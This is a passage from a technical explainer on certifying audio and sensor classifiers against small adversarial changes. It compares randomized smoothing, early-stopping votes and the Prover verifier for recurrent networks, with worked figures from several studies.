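The device still has to find the winner of the vote, and an attack close to the certified radius can bring that vote near a tie. A safety margin solves this problem. For a clip with radius R and a change of size r, the theorem's proof guarantees the winning class a share of at least

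Φ((R − r)/σ).

If R exceeds r by half a σ, that share is at least 69%, and a vote over 100 copies picks the wrong answer less than once in 10,000 tries. In the digit study with σ = 0.5, for example, the denoised classifier had a certified accuracy of 35% at a radius of 0.5. A device using 100 copies would therefore label about 35% of similar clips correctly under any attack of size up to 0.25, compared with 40% for the ideal vote.

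Classifying a hundred noisy copies takes 1.2 seconds on the Cortex-M7 and, for the activity model, 0.1 seconds on the phone. To save more time, a keyword spotter could run its network once on each window and vote only when that run detects the keyword. The guarantee would then cover false activations but not missed keywords, because an attacker could prevent the vote by fooling the single run.

Certifying each live decision makes sense if the device acts on the result, for instance by asking the user to repeat an uncertified command. With the usual failure probability of 0.001, even a unanimous vote needs at least ten noisy copies to certify anything. The system in *Hello Edge* made ten decisions a second, which leaves time for only eight copies per decision. At one decision a second, it could run 83 copies for each. If it used ten of them to choose a candidate answer, a unanimous vote of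 the other 73 would certify a radius of 1.34σ.

### Stopping the vote early

The standard procedure fixes the number of copies in advance, even when a few dozen would be enough. Voráček replaces the single confidence interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that are all correct simultaneously with the chosen probability. The device can therefore check the result as votes come in and stop once they establish whether the radius reaches a required value.

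One version of early stopping checks the vote after 2, 4, 8, 16 copies and so on, and gives the k-th check a failure probability of α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities add up to α, so the repeated checks do not weaken the guarantee. A keyword spotter that has to certify a radius of 0.5σ needs a vote share above 69%. If the vote is unanimous, it can stop after 32 copies, which takes about 0.4 seconds on the Cortex-M7. Inputs with a vote share close to 69% still need many copies, as does certifying a radius of several σ.

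For streams, the one-copy classifier needs no vote, but it guarantees only average accuracy. *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (Franco, Kempkes and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a quantum search algorithm on future hardware to reduce the number of samples to roughly its square root. This applies only to data encoded as bits and noise that flips them.

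### Attackers with and without access to the signal

The theorem covers an attacker who knows everything about the classifier and can make any sufficiently small change to the digital signal. An attacker with that much access could often replace the whole recording, so the size limit needs a justification. One justification is that the attacker may need to avoid detection, for example by a person who listens to the clip or looks at the readings.

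An attacker in the room can reach the classifier only through the microphone. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) cites two 2019 studies as evidence that attacks on audio classifiers can work in the real world. One of them used music to attack a wake-word detector. Sound from a loudspeaker adds to the speech, so the smoothing theorem covers such an attack if the sound is quiet enough when it reaches the microphone.

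The quiet-noise keyword certificates cover only extremely quiet added sounds. Normal conversation is about 60 dB, so a sound 66 dB below it would be too faint for people to hear. The background noise in a room that seems silent is much louder than that. The digit study's radius of 0.25 corresponds to a sound of about 32 dB, similar to a quiet bedroom, but that classifier got most digits wrong. An echo of the speech or a rotated sensor usually changes the signal by far more than either certificate allows.

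The attacks on motion-sensor data in earlier sections altered stored recordings or features, so they do not show what someone without access to the device could do. Evidence on physical limits comes from a related technology that recognizes activities from how a person's body disturbs Wi-Fi signals. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) attacked five types of network on four public datasets, comparing unrestricted digital changes with changes that keep the correlations of a real radio channel across time, frequency and antennas.

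The physical restrictions greatly reduced the attacks' success and increased the computation they required. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that the danger from a real transmitter is substantially lower than unrestricted digital attacks suggest. Activity recognition was still much more vulnerable than person identification, and simple networks resisted attacks better than larger ones.

A smoothing certificate is similarly overcautious because it covers digital changes that no transmitter or loudspeaker could produce. A physical attacker may therefore need a larger change than the certified radius suggests. But the attacker isn't limited to that radius and can easily turn up a loudspeaker.

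### Whether a certificate makes a system secure

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate does not show that the answer is right or that nobody has already altered the input. Suppose an attacker changes a recording of "stop" by more than its certified radius, and the classifier then labels 99% of the noisy copies "go". With 10,000 copies, the device would certify "go" with a radius of about 2.2σ.

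They add that certificates can help attackers by showing them which changes cannot succeed, so only trusted people should see them. An owner who hears "guaranteed" may also neglect other protections. They think the only reliable information from live certification is a missing certificate, which signals that an answer might be easy to change.

The main objection applies more to live certificates than to certified accuracy, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. A device that votes without computing a radius also cannot reveal one. Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that a prediction stays constant if the attacker is known to stay within the certified radius.

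Voráček points out that defenses without a proof may fail when someone finds a stronger attack. This may have happened to the digit purifier in the student rerun, but no stronger attack can lower the digit study's certified accuracy, because it is a proven lower bound. Such a bound is worth having, but for keyword spotting, the guarantees so far either cover only changes too small to stop a real attacker or come with too many errors for a usable product.

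### Exact verification of recurrent networks

Verification proves robustness without noise or voting. It tracks all the signals an attacker could produce as they pass through the network and checks that they all get the same answer. Ryou and colleagues built a verifier called Prover for recurrent networks, which read a signal in short frames and carry a memory from one frame to the next. Cullen and colleagues call such methods exact because the proof has no sampling error. Prover can still fail to verify a robust input because it works with an enlarged set of possible signals.

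The proof starts with an interval for each value of the waveform, from s − ε to s + ε. Prover then works through the feature conversion and the network, enclosing each step between simple bounds:

1. Steps that only multiply and add, such as the Fourier transform, need no approximation.
2. For squares and logarithms, Prover uses one straight line above the curve and one below. If x lies between 2 and 4, for example, then x² lies between 6x − 9 and 6x − 8.
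3. The network's memory units multiply two curved functions together, so they need planes instead of lines. Prover fits a plane to sampled points, calculates the largest amount by which it crosses the true surface, and shifts it by that amount.
4. To compare the correct word's score with another word's, Prover replaces each quantity with its bounds in terms of earlier ones until only the waveform is left. If the correct score is provably higher than every other score, the answer cannot change.

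The tightest plane for one unit is not always best for the whole network, so Prover computes five candidate planes for each bound and adjusts their mixture to make the final proof succeed. In a small example by Ryou and colleagues, single planes gave a lower bound of −0.11 on the score difference, which was too low to verify the input. The mixture raised the bound to 0.01, which was enough.

They tested Prover on spoken digits, all 35 words of Speech Commands, and a six-activity version of HAPT, the activity dataset from the section on statistical guarantees. The shares below include only inputs that the network classified correctly.

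| Task | Memory layers × units | Network accuracy | Largest change, relative to the clip's peak | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits, single planes | 2 × 32 | 83.6% | −90 dB | 86% |
| Spoken digits, single planes | 2 × 32 | 83.6% | −80 dB | 70% |
| Speech Commands, mixed planes | 2 × 50 | 80% | −110 dB | 75% |
| Speech Commands, mixed planes | 2 × 50 | 80% | −100 dB | 46% |
| Activities, both versions | 4 × 256 | 88% | curve only | curve only |

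The researchers verified twice as many digit clips at −70 dB with mixed planes as with single planes, and more activity recordings at every size of change. The bounds on the feature conversion mattered just as much. When the researchers replaced the sloping lines with plain intervals, the share of digits verified at −80 dB fell from 70% to 20%.

At −100 dB, the verified changes to each value are at most one hundred-thousandth of the clip's peak. Even for a clip that peaks at full scale, that is only a third of the smallest step in a 16-bit file.

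These decibel figures compare peaks, so they must be converted before they can be compared with the smoothing results. If a clip's peak is about 18 dB above its RMS level, as in Park and colleagues' keyword clips, changing every value by the −100 dB limit produces a change 82 dB below the speech. The network classifies 80% of clips correctly and Prover verifies 46% of those, so certified accuracy is about 37%. Smoothing at σ = 0.01 certified at least 42% of clips against changes about three times as large, at 72 dB below the speech. The comparison is only rough, because the networks differed and smoothing was tested on an easier task, with 12 possible answers instead of 35.

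### Comparing the two guarantees

| | Randomized smoothing | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the change | Total ℓ2 size | Size of the change to each value |
| Chance of a false certificate | Usually at most 0.1% | None from sampling |
| Base classifier | Any | Recurrent network with operations that Prover can bound |
| Effect on accuracy | Noise usually lowers it | None |
| Runs per decision on the device | Many, except with the one-copy method | One |

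The two limits cover different attacks. A single loud click can exceed Prover's limit but stay within an ℓ2 radius, because the other values do not change. A faint hiss across the whole clip can exceed the ℓ2 radius while staying within Prover's limit.

Prover is also too slow for live use. Ryou and colleagues tested it on images of handwritten digits, which they fed to the network in slices. The average proof took between 14.5 and 52.4 seconds per image on a graphics card, depending on the network. Longer sequences are harder to verify because approximation errors build up. With otherwise identical settings, Prover verified 91% of images cut into four slices but 63% of images cut into seven.

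A manufacturer could still verify a test set in advance and install the ordinary network, which then runs once per decision at full accuracy. But microcontrollers usually run a version of the network with its numbers rounded to 8 bits. A proof for the original network does not automatically cover the rounded one, so the verifier would have to account for the rounding.
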